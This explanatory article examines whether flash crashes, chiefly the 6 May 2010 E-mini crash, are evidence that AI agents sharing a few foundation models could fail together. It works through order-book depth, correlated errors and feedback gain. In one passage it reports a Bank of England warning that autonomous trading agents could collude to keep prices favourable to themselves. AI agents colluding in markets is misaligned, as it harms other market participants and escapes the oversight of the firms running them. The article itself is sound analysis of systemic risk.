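# Flash crashes as evidence about correlated failure among AI agents

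## What is a flash crash, and why is it cited in arguments about AI agents?

A flash crash is a large, very fast move in a market price that happens without matching news and mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The move is usually downward; an upward one is called a flash rally. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, US stock prices collapsed and then rebounded within minutes. US government bonds had a flash rally in October 2014, and the pound had a flash crash in October 2016. Automated trading was widespread in all three markets.

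Flash crashes are now cited in debates about AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as placing orders, as well as answer questions. More and more of these agents run on a few large models from a few companies. If trading programs that resembled one another could crash a market in minutes, agents that share a model might do something similar, in markets or elsewhere. Whether flash crashes support that worry depends on what went wrong inside the markets, and understanding that requires knowing how an electronic market works.

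### How an electronic market sets a price

An exchange keeps an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trader who can wait posts an offer, such as to buy 500 shares at $100 each. A trader who wants to sell immediately sends an order that the exchange's computer matches with the highest waiting offer to buy, then with the next highest, until all the shares are sold. The price on the screen is the price of the latest match, and nobody at the exchange judges what the share is worth.

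The quantity waiting in the book is its depth. Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price, and price impact is how far the price does move when someone buys or sells a given quantity. An invented example shows how much depth matters. Suppose someone sells 2,000 shares at once, into one of two books:

| Price offered by buyers | Shares wanted, deep book | Shares wanted, thin book |
|---|---|---|
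| $100.00 | 500 | 50 |
| $99.99 | 800 | 0 |
| $99.98 | 700 | 0 |
| $99.90 | 2,000 | 100 |
| $99.00 | 5,000 | 150 |
| $95.00 | 5,000 | 700 |
| $90.00 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

In the deep book, the order uses up the top three rows and the price falls by two cents. In the thin book, the same order pushes the price down 10%, to $90.00, and the seller receives an average of $93.17 a share. The price falls further only because most of the waiting buyers have left. The company's value and the seller's eagerness to sell haven't changed. Such falls therefore tend to reverse, because people buy once they notice a $100 share trading at $90 with no bad news.

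Much of the depth comes from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell, earn the small difference in price, and try to hold little inventory. In electronic markets, many of them are high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms that trade by computer at very high speed and hold positions briefly. Many HFTs have no obligation to keep offering to trade. An HFT that keeps buying while the price drops accumulates shares that are losing value, and it can't rule out that the sellers know something it doesn't. Its program will therefore lower the price it offers or cancel its orders, which takes a tiny fraction of a second.

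Other programs do the selling. A pension fund that wants to sell a large holding usually hands it to an execution algorithm, which splits the order into small pieces and sells them over time. Some of these algorithms sell on a fixed schedule. Others aim for a fixed share of recent trading volume, so they sell faster when others trade more, whatever the price. Stop-loss orders, which trigger automatic sales once the price falls to a set level, add to the selling as the price drops.

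The term "flash crash" describes only how a price moves, not why. One clumsy seller in a market with few buy orders can cause the same sharp fall and recovery as a hundred programs selling on the same signal. Much of the disagreement about what flash crashes mean for AI comes from this ambiguity about their cause.

### From trading programs to shared models

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that many products then reuse. The language models behind most current AI agents are foundation models. A trading firm that builds an agent on one adds its own instructions, data and software tools but doesn't build the model. Two rival firms may therefore be using the same model, even if they have never shared code with each other.

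A monoculture is a population of decision-makers that relies on one model or very few. The worry is that monocultures lead to correlated failure, in which many agents err at the same time and in the same direction more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two agents each misjudge one situation in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one situation in ten thousand. If they share a model and see the same data, both could be wrong in as many as one in a hundred.

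In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, Jon Danielsson (2026) expects finance to become such a monoculture. Only a handful of companies can afford the computing power, data and talent for a frontier model, so most banks and funds will probably rent from the same few. They also buy their market data from the same few vendors. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add less variety than one might hope, because their developers train them on much the same data. Danielsson expects the authorities to become part of the monoculture too. A supervisor that uses the same model as the banks shares its blind spots, and may then take everyone's agreement as evidence that all is well.

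### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the case from flash crashes to AI agents runs like this:

1. In past flash crashes, automated traders behaved alike. Many of them sold, or withdrew their offers to buy, at the same time.
2. Their likeness amplified the shock, so the price moved much further than it would have among more varied traders.
3. AI agents that share a few foundation models will behave at least as much alike as those traders did.
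4. So deploying many such agents risks similar failures.

Regulators can tell whether traders behaved alike in 2010, 2014 and 2016 from records of which accounts traded, in which direction and when. Showing that their similarity made the price swings worse is harder, because it requires a comparison with a market of more varied traders, which never existed.

The premise that AI agents are at least as much alike as the trading programs of a decade ago requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers can give many models the same task and count how often they agree, but comparing them with the older programs requires a measure that fits both. Agreement on test questions may also be a poor guide to agreement in trading. Two agents can summarise a news story in nearly the same words and still place opposite orders because one works for a pension fund and the other for a short seller.

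The conclusion also depends on an assumption that isn't in the list, that the agents quickly affect one another through something they share, as traders do through a price. A million travel-booking agents could all misread the same airline rule on the same morning. That failure would be correlated and expensive, but no agent's mistake would cause another agent to make a worse one.

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

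Danielsson comes closest to asserting the whole argument. In the slides, Danielsson argues that institutions running the same model see the same risk at the same moment and act on it together. When they all sell, there are no buyers, and the price falls further than the news warrants. Danielsson sees similar dynamics in August 2007, when funds with the same strategies unwound their positions together, and in "several recent flash crashes". Danielsson doesn't name those crashes in the slides, so the historical premises rest on expert judgement and aren't demonstrated.

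Danielsson also says that AI need not make things worse. An institution hit by a shock can either run, by selling and cutting its lending, or stay. If the shock looks manageable, it is more profitable to stay and even buy, and an AI that does so steadies the market. If survival is in doubt, the best move is to run before the others do. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while the slower Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Danielsson thinks a monoculture makes a joint run more likely, because institutions using the same models would interpret signals the same way. But that reasoning also seems to make it more likely that they all stay, so similarity would amplify whichever choice they make.

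Danielsson's work with Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada is cautious in the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) wrote that AI will either raise systemic risk or help stabilise the system, depending on factors such as the severity of the shock and the AI's objectives. In a later brief for central banks, they concluded that AI does not appear to pose a fundamental threat to financial stability, and that it works through existing weaknesses, including synchronisation and speed (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025).

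Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial sector surveillance, draws the link to flash crashes most directly. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) writes that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. This could happen even if the systems used different models, as long as they read the same headline. Adrian does worry about dependence on a few model providers, but mainly because an outage or a cyberattack at one of them could hit many institutions at once. He also credits AI with better liquidity and lower trading costs in normal conditions. Neither Adrian nor Danielsson cites a flash crash already caused by agents on a shared foundation model.

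Concern at the Bank of England has grown over about two years. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) asked whether AI trading could harm financial stability. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. According to a summary by the legal news site FIN, one of the two dangers in his speech was a "brittle and highly correlated" market. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though herding was something to watch, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

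Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech that the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists as "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity. The threat to liquidity is the closest to a flash crash, because less liquidity means a thin order book, as in the example above. Collusion is a separate problem, because agents that quietly keep prices favourable to themselves are not making a mistake and may benefit from a calm market.

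Hall's committee also examined, in its November 2026 assessment, what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. An earlier committee report came closer to the full argument. According to Gizmodo, the Bank feared that firms relying on a few foundation models could converge on similar strategies, and that events like the 2010 crash could become more common.

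The broadest version of the argument comes from outside central banking. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) catalogue what can go wrong when many AI agents interact in markets, war and infrastructure. They argue that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, citing, among other sources, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues' 2017 study of the 2010 flash crash. The report classes "homogeneity and correlated failures" as a network effect and feedback loops as a destabilising dynamic. This distinction is useful because the argument from flash crashes needs both similar agents and a process that turns their similarity into a bigger shock. The report has several dozen authors, but it states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so the number of authors is weak evidence of how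 many experts accept this one.

Some people cite flash crashes as a warning about the unpredictability of AI agents rather than their similarity. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier worries that agents learn how people think while people cannot reliably anticipate the agents (Brunnermeier 2026). The slides for the talk cite the succession of flash crashes and add that AI traders would make the market's reactions "even more erratic". This worry would apply even if the agents differed from one another.

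### The case against the analogy

A sceptic can accept that shared models are risky and still deny that flash crashes are evidence of that risk. In the thin order book above, a single seller was enough to push the price down 10%, even if no two traders shared a strategy. The buyers who left had good reason to do so, whatever software they used, because it is dangerous for anyone to keep offering to buy during a sudden fall. Fifty market makers running unrelated programs could all cancel their orders within the same second. On this reading, a flash crash is a failure of liquidity and market design, because the exchange lets orders execute against a nearly empty book, market makers are free to withdraw, and stop-loss orders trigger automatically. The remedy would be trading pauses and rules that preserve depth, while a greater variety of models would do little.

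Some sceptics argue more broadly that AI changes nothing essential for financial stability. World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* rejects this "business as usual" view because earlier technologies informed human decision-makers, whereas AI makes decisions itself. That argument is weak when applied to flash crashes, since execution algorithms and HFT programs were already placing orders without a human in 2010. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF found that most uses of AI in markets at the time extended existing trends in machine learning, and thought AI might even reduce risk by deepening liquidity and improving risk management. AI agents have become far more capable in the two years since, but it is still possible that AI will deepen liquidity.

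The sceptic's account and the argument from likeness can both be true of the same crash. Liquidity vanishes when many traders withdraw their offers at about the same time, and the implications for AI agents depend on why they do so. If the danger would have driven out any sensible trader at that moment, replacing fifty different trading programs with fifty copies of one model changes little. If the traders left together because they judged the danger in the same way, the replacement makes matters worse. Programs with different limits drop out one after another as the price falls, so some are still buying after others have gone, whereas copies of one model given the same data and instructions may all reach their limit at the same price.

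## How can many agents that act alike amplify a shock?

If fifty trading programs all start selling in the same second, they may be running on the same model and misjudging the situation in the same way. They may also be running on different models that have received the same false figure. Or they may have nothing in common except the market, so that one program's sale lowers the price, which triggers the next program's sale. These three causes call for different remedies, and only the shared model is a monoculture in the strict sense.

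### A shared model, a shared input, or the price itself

Agents that share a model can fail together even when their information is accurate. Suppose a model has learned to treat a late company report as a sign of fraud. When a company reports late for a harmless reason, every agent running on that model may sell the company's shares, even agents that belong to rival firms and get their news from different vendors.

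Agents that share no code can still fail together if they act on the same faulty data. On 8 September 2008, a six-year-old story about a reorganisation at United Airlines reached several newsfeeds, including Bloomberg's, as breaking news, and investors sold the airline's shares heavily. Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011), in *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, a review for the UK government, cite the episode as evidence that some high-frequency programs react to news mechanically.

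Agents can affect one another through the price without sharing a model or making the same error. The simplest example in the review is a chain of stop-loss orders. A sale pushes the price down to the highest stop level and triggers the order there, which pushes the price down to the next level, and so on. This can happen whether the orders belong to one firm or to many.

Another feedback loop runs through market makers and doesn't require anyone to decide to sell. When the market becomes volatile, many market makers widen their spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Incoming trades alternate between these two prices, so a wider spread makes the recorded price jump more. A program that measures volatility from those jumps then widens its spread again. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) argues that this loop is probably the origin of most "spontaneous" liquidity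 crises, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result. Each program is acting cautiously. As Zigrand and colleagues stress, the programs don't have to observe one another, because each affects the price to which the others respond.

The routes can also combine, as when a false headline causes the first sales and the falling price causes the rest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theory of fleets of agents on one foundation model, likewise treats common shocks, contagion and agents' responses to one another as separate channels.

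### Why the price chart cannot settle the cause

Any of these routes could make a price drop 10% in two minutes and then recover. Telling them apart is a general difficulty in social science, which Manski (1991) named the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Members of a group may behave alike because each responds to what the others do, or because they are similar people in similar circumstances, and it is hard to tell which from data on their behaviour. Markets are among Manski's examples, since a buyer's demand depends on the price, which depends partly on everyone's demand.

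In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move at the same time. An observer who knew nothing about optics could watch for years without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

More detailed records help somewhat in identifying what caused the selling. If a false headline caused it, most of the sell orders should arrive just after the headline, before the price has moved far. If the falling price caused it, the orders should follow the fall step by step. But when programs react within thousandths of a second, the two patterns can be hard to tell apart.

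Investigators can learn more by experiment if they have access to the programs. They can replay the day's data to a program while holding the price steady. If it still sells, the falling price wasn't needed to trigger the sale. They can then correct the headline and see whether the selling stops. If agents on one model still sell when the data is correct and the price is steady, and agents on other models don't, the shared model is the most likely cause.

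It matters which route amplified a shock, because a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, using several different models would not have corrected the date on the United Airlines story, and a second newsfeed would not have stopped a chain of stop-loss orders.

### Why adding agents does not remove a shared error

Large groups often judge better than individuals because their members' errors cancel out. The more strongly agents' errors are correlated, the less they cancel out.

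Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's errors average zero over many occasions and have variance s², the average squared error. Their typical size is the standard deviation, s. Let r be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different agents. There are N variances of s² and N(N−1) covariances that average r·s². The average error is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

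Variance of the average error = [N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²] / N² = (1−r)·s²/N + r·s²

The term (1−r)·s²/N shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows. The term r·s² doesn't depend on N, so adding agents can't bring the variance of the average error below it. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error for s² = 1. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from real agents.

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
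|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

If each agent's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the average error of 100 agents has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r = 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.7/100 + 0.3 = 0.307, and its standard deviation is about 0.55. About 3.3 independent agents would do as well, since 1/0.307 is about 3.3. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 barely reduces the error, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any single pair, limits the group to the equivalent of 20 independent agents, however many it has.

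The difference is even larger for rare, severe errors. Suppose that a sell-off starts when the average estimate is too low by 1 or more, and that the errors follow a bell curve. With 100 independent agents, the average would have to fall ten standard deviations below its expected value, which in practice never happens. At r = 0.3, a sell-off starts about one time in 28.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language-model traders and separates the errors shared only by agents from one model family from those shared by all agents. This distinction shows how much mixing models can reduce correlation. Suppose the agents have a correlation of 0.3, with 0.2 coming from their shared model and 0.1 from their shared data. If they are split equally among four unrelated models, only about a quarter of the pairs still share a model,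 so the average correlation falls to 0.15 and the ceiling rises from the equivalent of 3.3 independent agents to 6.7. Even with unlimited unrelated models, the ceiling would be 10, because all the agents would still use the same data.

A correlation measured on calm days may also understate the correlation during a shock. Zigrand and colleagues argue that the diversity of traders in a market can change, and give the example of a limit on the measured risk of each trader's holdings. In normal times, bold and cautious traders act differently. After a shock, measured risk jumps, and the bold traders hit the limit first and have to sell the same risky assets. Their sales lower the price and raise measured risk again, which forces more traders to sell. On such a day, r could be close to 1 among traders whose behavior had seemed unrelated for months.

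### How a fall in price feeds itself

The variance formula describes how wrong the agents are at one moment, before anyone reacts to the resulting price. To add the reactions, suppose that a shock lowers the price by x percent, and that the agents respond by selling enough to lower it by a further g·x. They respond to that fall too, which lowers the price by another g²·x, and so on. The number g is the feedback gain, the further price move that agents' reactions cause for each unit of initial move. As long as g lies between −1 and 1, the total settles at a finite size:

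Total move = x + g·x + g²·x + … = x/(1−g)

The gain, g, is the number of agents times the number of shares each sells for every 1% fall times the price impact of each share. Suppose 100 agents each sell 1,000 shares for every 1% fall, and selling 200,000 shares lowers the price by 1%. Then g = 100 × 1,000/200,000 = 0.5. The next table shows the effect of an invented 1% shock over several rounds of reactions.

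| Feedback gain | Initial fall | After one reaction | After two | After three | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.75% | 0.63% | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 1.00% | 1.50% | 1.75% | 1.88% | 2.00% |
| 0.9 | 1.00% | 1.90% | 2.71% | 3.44% | 10.00% |
| 1.1 | 1.00% | 2.10% | 3.31% | 4.64% | No limit |

At a gain of 0.5, the final fall is twice the initial shock. With 180 of these agents instead of 100, the gain is 0.9 and the final fall is ten times the initial shock, so 80% more agents make the fall five times as large. At a gain of 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before. The formula then has no finite answer, and the price falls until the agents run out of shares, new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

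Losing market depth raises the gain, just as adding sellers does. If market makers withdraw until selling 100,000 shares moves the price by 1%, the original 100 agents reach a gain of 1 without changing their behaviour.

In *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets*, Inoua (2015) derives a gain of this form for traders who buy when they expect a rise and sell when they expect a fall. Inoua argues that the gain is normally below 1, because the flow of new orders is small compared with the orders already waiting. But the gain varies with the number of active traders and the depth of the order book. If it occasionally rises above 1, extreme price moves become far more common than a bell curve would predict, even when the outside shocks are mild.

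A market can therefore look safe until shortly before it becomes unstable. Zigrand and colleagues compare such a market to the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that swayed when too many people walked on it. Engineers put the critical number of walkers at 156. With fewer people, their steps largely cancelled out, and the bridge's motion would have given an observer little warning that a few dozen more walkers would set it swinging.

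The speed of a shock can matter as well as its size. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (Bainier, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) models stop-loss orders that compare the current price with a moving average of recent prices. If the price falls slowly, the average follows it down and few orders trigger. A fast fall of the same size opens a gap between the price and the average, and many orders trigger together. The market becomes fragile when price impact, multiplied by the extra selling for each further unit of fall, exceeds 1. A fast shock, even one that is only a false report, can then set off a cascade. The model is a mathematical illustration, not fitted to market data, but it shows how a shared input can start a wave of selling that the falling price then sustains.

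The effects of correlated errors and feedback also multiply. Suppose each unit of average error moves the price by 1%. With 100 independent agents, the typical initial move is 0.1%, and feedback with a gain of 0.9 increases it to 1%. If the agents' errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, the typical initial move is 0.55% and the final move is 5.5%. The travel-booking agents that all misread the same airline rule have highly correlated errors but no feedback gain, so their initial mistake doesn't grow.

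The formula also shows why a price chart alone can't separate the original shock from the reactions that amplified it. A 10% fall could be a 1% shock at a gain of 0.9, a 5% shock at a gain of 0.5, or a 10% shock to which nobody reacted. Manski's equations for social groups contain the same multiplier, and data on those groups often can't show how much of an outcome comes from the original cause and how much from people's reactions to one another.

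### Why likeness alone does not predict a crash

The gain depends on how much the agents sell in total as the price falls, not on how alike they are. A hundred agents that each sell 1,000 shares for every 1% fall produce the same gain as a hundred very different agents whose sales average 1,000. Variety lowers the gain only if it brings in agents that sell less or that buy. In the example above, 200 identical sellers produce a gain of 1. If 50 of them instead each buy as many shares as each of the others sells, the gain drops to 0.5.

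If 100 identical agents instead each buy 1,000 shares for every 1% fall, the gain is −0.5 and the 1% shock shrinks to 0.67%. These agents are as alike as the sellers were, and could all be copies of one model. Inoua similarly finds that when traders buy less as the price rises, the price settles at the asset's underlying value instead of moving further from it, provided that the traders don't react too strongly.

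That condition matters for copies of one model. If 300 such agents all buy at the same instant after a price fall, the gain is −1.5. Their orders turn a 1% fall into a 0.5% rise. They then sell in response to the rise, and the price ends the next round 1.75% below its level before the first fall. The swings keep growing, even though every agent is trying to buy low and sell high.

Evidence that agents agree with one another is of little use for understanding crashes unless it also shows what they do when the price falls. In *Do Institutional Investors Destabilize Stock Prices?*, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) separately measured herding among pension fund managers, which is buying or selling the same stocks at the same time, and positive-feedback trading, which is buying stocks that have risen and selling those that have fallen. They found no evidence that either was substantial,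 except in small stocks. Their data were quarterly, so the result does not directly apply to what happens within minutes, but the same two measurements would be useful for AI agents.

*Can Feedback Traders Rock the Markets?*, by Tambakis, describes a model in which a market's stability depends on both its liquidity and how concentrated investors' beliefs are. A more liquid market could therefore tolerate a degree of agreement among investors that would destabilise a less liquid one.

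When agents act only at a set limit, those with identical limits can be less likely to set off a chain reaction than those with varied limits. Zigrand and colleagues borrow an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which a thousand people decide one by one whether to riot. If each will join only after seeing 20 others riot, nobody starts. But if the limits vary, so that ten people will riot regardless, ten more will join once ten are rioting, another ten once 20 are, and so on, everyone riots.

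The same arithmetic works for sellers. Suppose ten agents each sell once, when the price has fallen to their limit, and each sale lowers the price by one percentage point:

| Limits of the ten agents | Final fall after a 1% shock | Final fall after a 5% shock |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 1% | 15% |
| At 1%, 2%, 3% … 10% | 11% | 15% |
| At 2%, 4%, 6% … 20% | 1% | 9% |

Closely spaced limits are the worst arrangement here, because each sale is just enough to trigger the next. Wide spacing works best, since the chain of sales stops before it reaches the last agents. If all the limits are identical, the market stays completely calm after a small shock but collapses after a larger one. If copies of one model do share a limit, months of steady trading through small shocks are poor evidence of how they will behave in a big one.

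### How prudence can make institutions alike

A system can become fragile in this way even when everyone in it is careful. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that diversification makes each institution less likely to fail but makes a crisis that strikes them together more likely.

An invented example shows how diversification can make each bank safer but joint failure more likely. There are two banks and two kinds of loan. Each kind has an 88% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing a fifth of its value and a 2% chance of losing two fifths, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses 15% or more of its assets. If each bank specialises in a different kind of loan, each has a 12% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1.4%. If each bank instead splits its assets equally between the two kinds, its chance of failing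 falls to 5%. But the banks now hold identical portfolios and always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1.4% to 5%.

The two banks together hold the same loans in both cases, so their combined losses are the same, but how often both fail at once changes. This matters if a joint failure brings extra costs. It usually does, because a surviving bank can buy a failed bank's assets, whereas two failed banks may have to sell to outsiders at a steep discount. Wagner finds that, with such costs, full diversification is no longer best for society, and the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

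The choice of an AI model could involve the same trade-off. Suppose many firms use different models, with an error variance of 1 and an average correlation of 0.1, so the variance of their average error has a floor of 0.10. They then all switch to a better model that halves each firm's error variance but raises the correlation to 0.3. The floor rises to 0.15. Every firm would see an improvement in its own tests, but none would see the higher correlation, because measuring it requires comparing errors across firms.

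## Did similar algorithms cause the 2010 US stock market crash?

Two US regulators investigated the crash of 6 May 2010 using trading records from many firms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stock markets. Their staffs published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

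The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Investors traded it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. SPY is a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share.

### The crash minute by minute

Investors were nervous well before the crash. They feared that Greece would default on its debt, and the euro began to fall sharply at about 1 p.m. Eastern time. By 2:30 the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and the waiting offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

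At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. Officials later identified the company to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The table shows what followed in the E-mini. Its prices come from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), an early draft of a study that used CFTC records.

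| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund's program starts selling | 1127.75 |
| 2:41–2:44 | HFTs, which had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the price falls about 3% | |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | HFTs trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% | |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's depth; the exchange pauses trading | 1056.00 |
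| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | 1056.75 |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes | |
| 3:06 | The price is almost back to its level at 2:32 | 1123.75 |

The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit when the same thing has different prices in two places. As the E-mini became cheap, they bought it and sold SPY or the underlying shares, which pushed those prices down too.

The exchange's computer automatically paused trading if the next trade would move the price by more than six index points. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have moved it by 6.5, so trading stopped for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then set a reopening price by auction. Prices steadied, then began to climb rapidly at 2:45:38.

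The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so more quickly, in the next six minutes, while the price was rising. By then, buyers had returned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term buyers took more than 110,000 contracts net between 2:45 and 3:08. This is strong evidence that the size of the sale alone cannot explain the crash, and that the earlier shortage of buy orders mattered a great deal.

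The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is weaker. The recovery started within seconds of the pause, and the CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that it had given traders time to reassess. But this was a single episode, and a price that had dropped 6% in 13 minutes might have attracted buyers anyway. Kirilenko's undated slides on *The Flash Crash* list how the pause worked as an open question.

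Many individual shares had their worst falls after the E-mini had begun to recover. At about 2:45, many trading firms' systems stopped automatically, as they were programmed to do when prices moved past set limits. People at the firms then had to decide whether to resume. They told the regulators they had worried about faulty data, mounting losses and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades. Because so many prices were falling at once, some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms widened their spreads, others offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely.

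Sell orders kept arriving. Stop-loss orders added to the selling, as did brokers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves but were now sending them to the exchanges. Where no real buyers were left, sellers traded against stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote at all times. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

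These trades were a small part of the total. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled the extreme trades that evening, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

### Why the seller sped up as the market fell

Volume targets are based on the idea that a busy market can absorb more selling. This works reasonably well on an ordinary day. In the slides, Kirilenko and colleagues counted the contracts that each group of traders bought and sold. Their figures imply that about 62,000 contracts changed hands between 2:32 and 2:45 on an average day earlier that week. At 9% of that pace, the program would have needed about three hours to sell 75,000 contracts.

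On 6 May, about 499,000 contracts changed hands in the same 13 minutes, eight times as many. The program sold 35,000 of them, or about 7%, slightly below its target. It finished the whole order in about 20 minutes.

Much of the extra volume came from traders who did not want to keep what they bought. Suppose the fund sells 100 contracts to one high-frequency trader (HFT), which sells them to a second, which sells them to a third. The exchange records 300 contracts of volume, although the fund has sold only 100. A program with a 9% target then sells 27 more. In the 15 seconds before the pause, HFTs traded over 27,000 contracts and kept about 200. A program following the 9% rule would sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume.

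This created a feedback loop. The fund's sales gave HFTs contracts to trade with one another, their trading raised the volume, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. The loop didn't require the programs to be alike. The fund's program set its selling rate by volume, regardless of its own holdings, while the HFTs' programs kept their holdings small.

A different rule would probably have done less damage. In the previous 12 months, only two traders had sold as much in the E-mini in a single day, and one of them was the same fund. That time, it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The comparison is imperfect because the market was already under stress on 6 May.

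The fund also did only part of the selling. Its 75,000 contracts were about 1.5% of the 5.1 million traded that day, though that percentage understates its effect, since most of the volume came from traders who bought about as much as they sold. Among investors who were selling to reduce their exposure, the fund accounted for about two fifths of net sales while prices fell. Many others wanted to sell at the same time, after a day of bad news from Europe.

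### What the high-frequency traders did

The most detailed evidence on the behaviour of each group comes from the published version of the study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*. They had the buyer's account, the seller's account, the price and the time of every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, for more than 15,000 accounts. (When they quote the regulators' account, they label 2:32 p.m. as Central time. It is Eastern time, and their own analysis correctly starts the crash at 1:32 Central.)

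Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts by how they traded, because the E-mini has no official market makers. They looked for accounts that traded often from 3 to 5 May but held only small positions, both during the day and at its end. They labelled the 16 busiest of these HFTs and the rest, nearly 200, market makers. Each account kept its label on 6 May, however it traded that day.

The 16 HFT accounts produced about 34% of the trading volume on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than about 1,500. The two groups combined could therefore take on less than a tenth of the fund's order.

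The slides' figures for 2:32 to 2:45 show who bought what the long-term sellers sold:

| Group | Contracts bought | Contracts sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term sellers | 10,502 | 94,101 | −83,599 |
| Long-term buyers | 78,359 | 28,694 | +49,665 |
| HFTs | 153,804 | 152,436 | +1,368 |
| Market makers | 33,694 | 32,489 | +1,205 |
| Opportunistic traders | 221,236 | 189,790 | +31,446 |
| Small traders | 947 | 1,032 | −85 |

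Long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Opportunistic traders, a mixed group that probably included many arbitrageurs, bought most of the difference. HFTs bought slightly more than they sold over the whole price decline. Their timing makes them suspect, because they bought early and then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the order book was emptying. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

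To test whether either group had changed its behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated an equation for each second of trading:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + β₀·Δp(t) + β₁·Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀·Δp(t−20) + error

Here y is the group's total holdings, p is the price, and Δ is the change over one second. A negative δ means the group tends to bring its holdings back towards zero. A positive β₀ means the group buys in seconds when the price rises and sells in seconds when the price falls.

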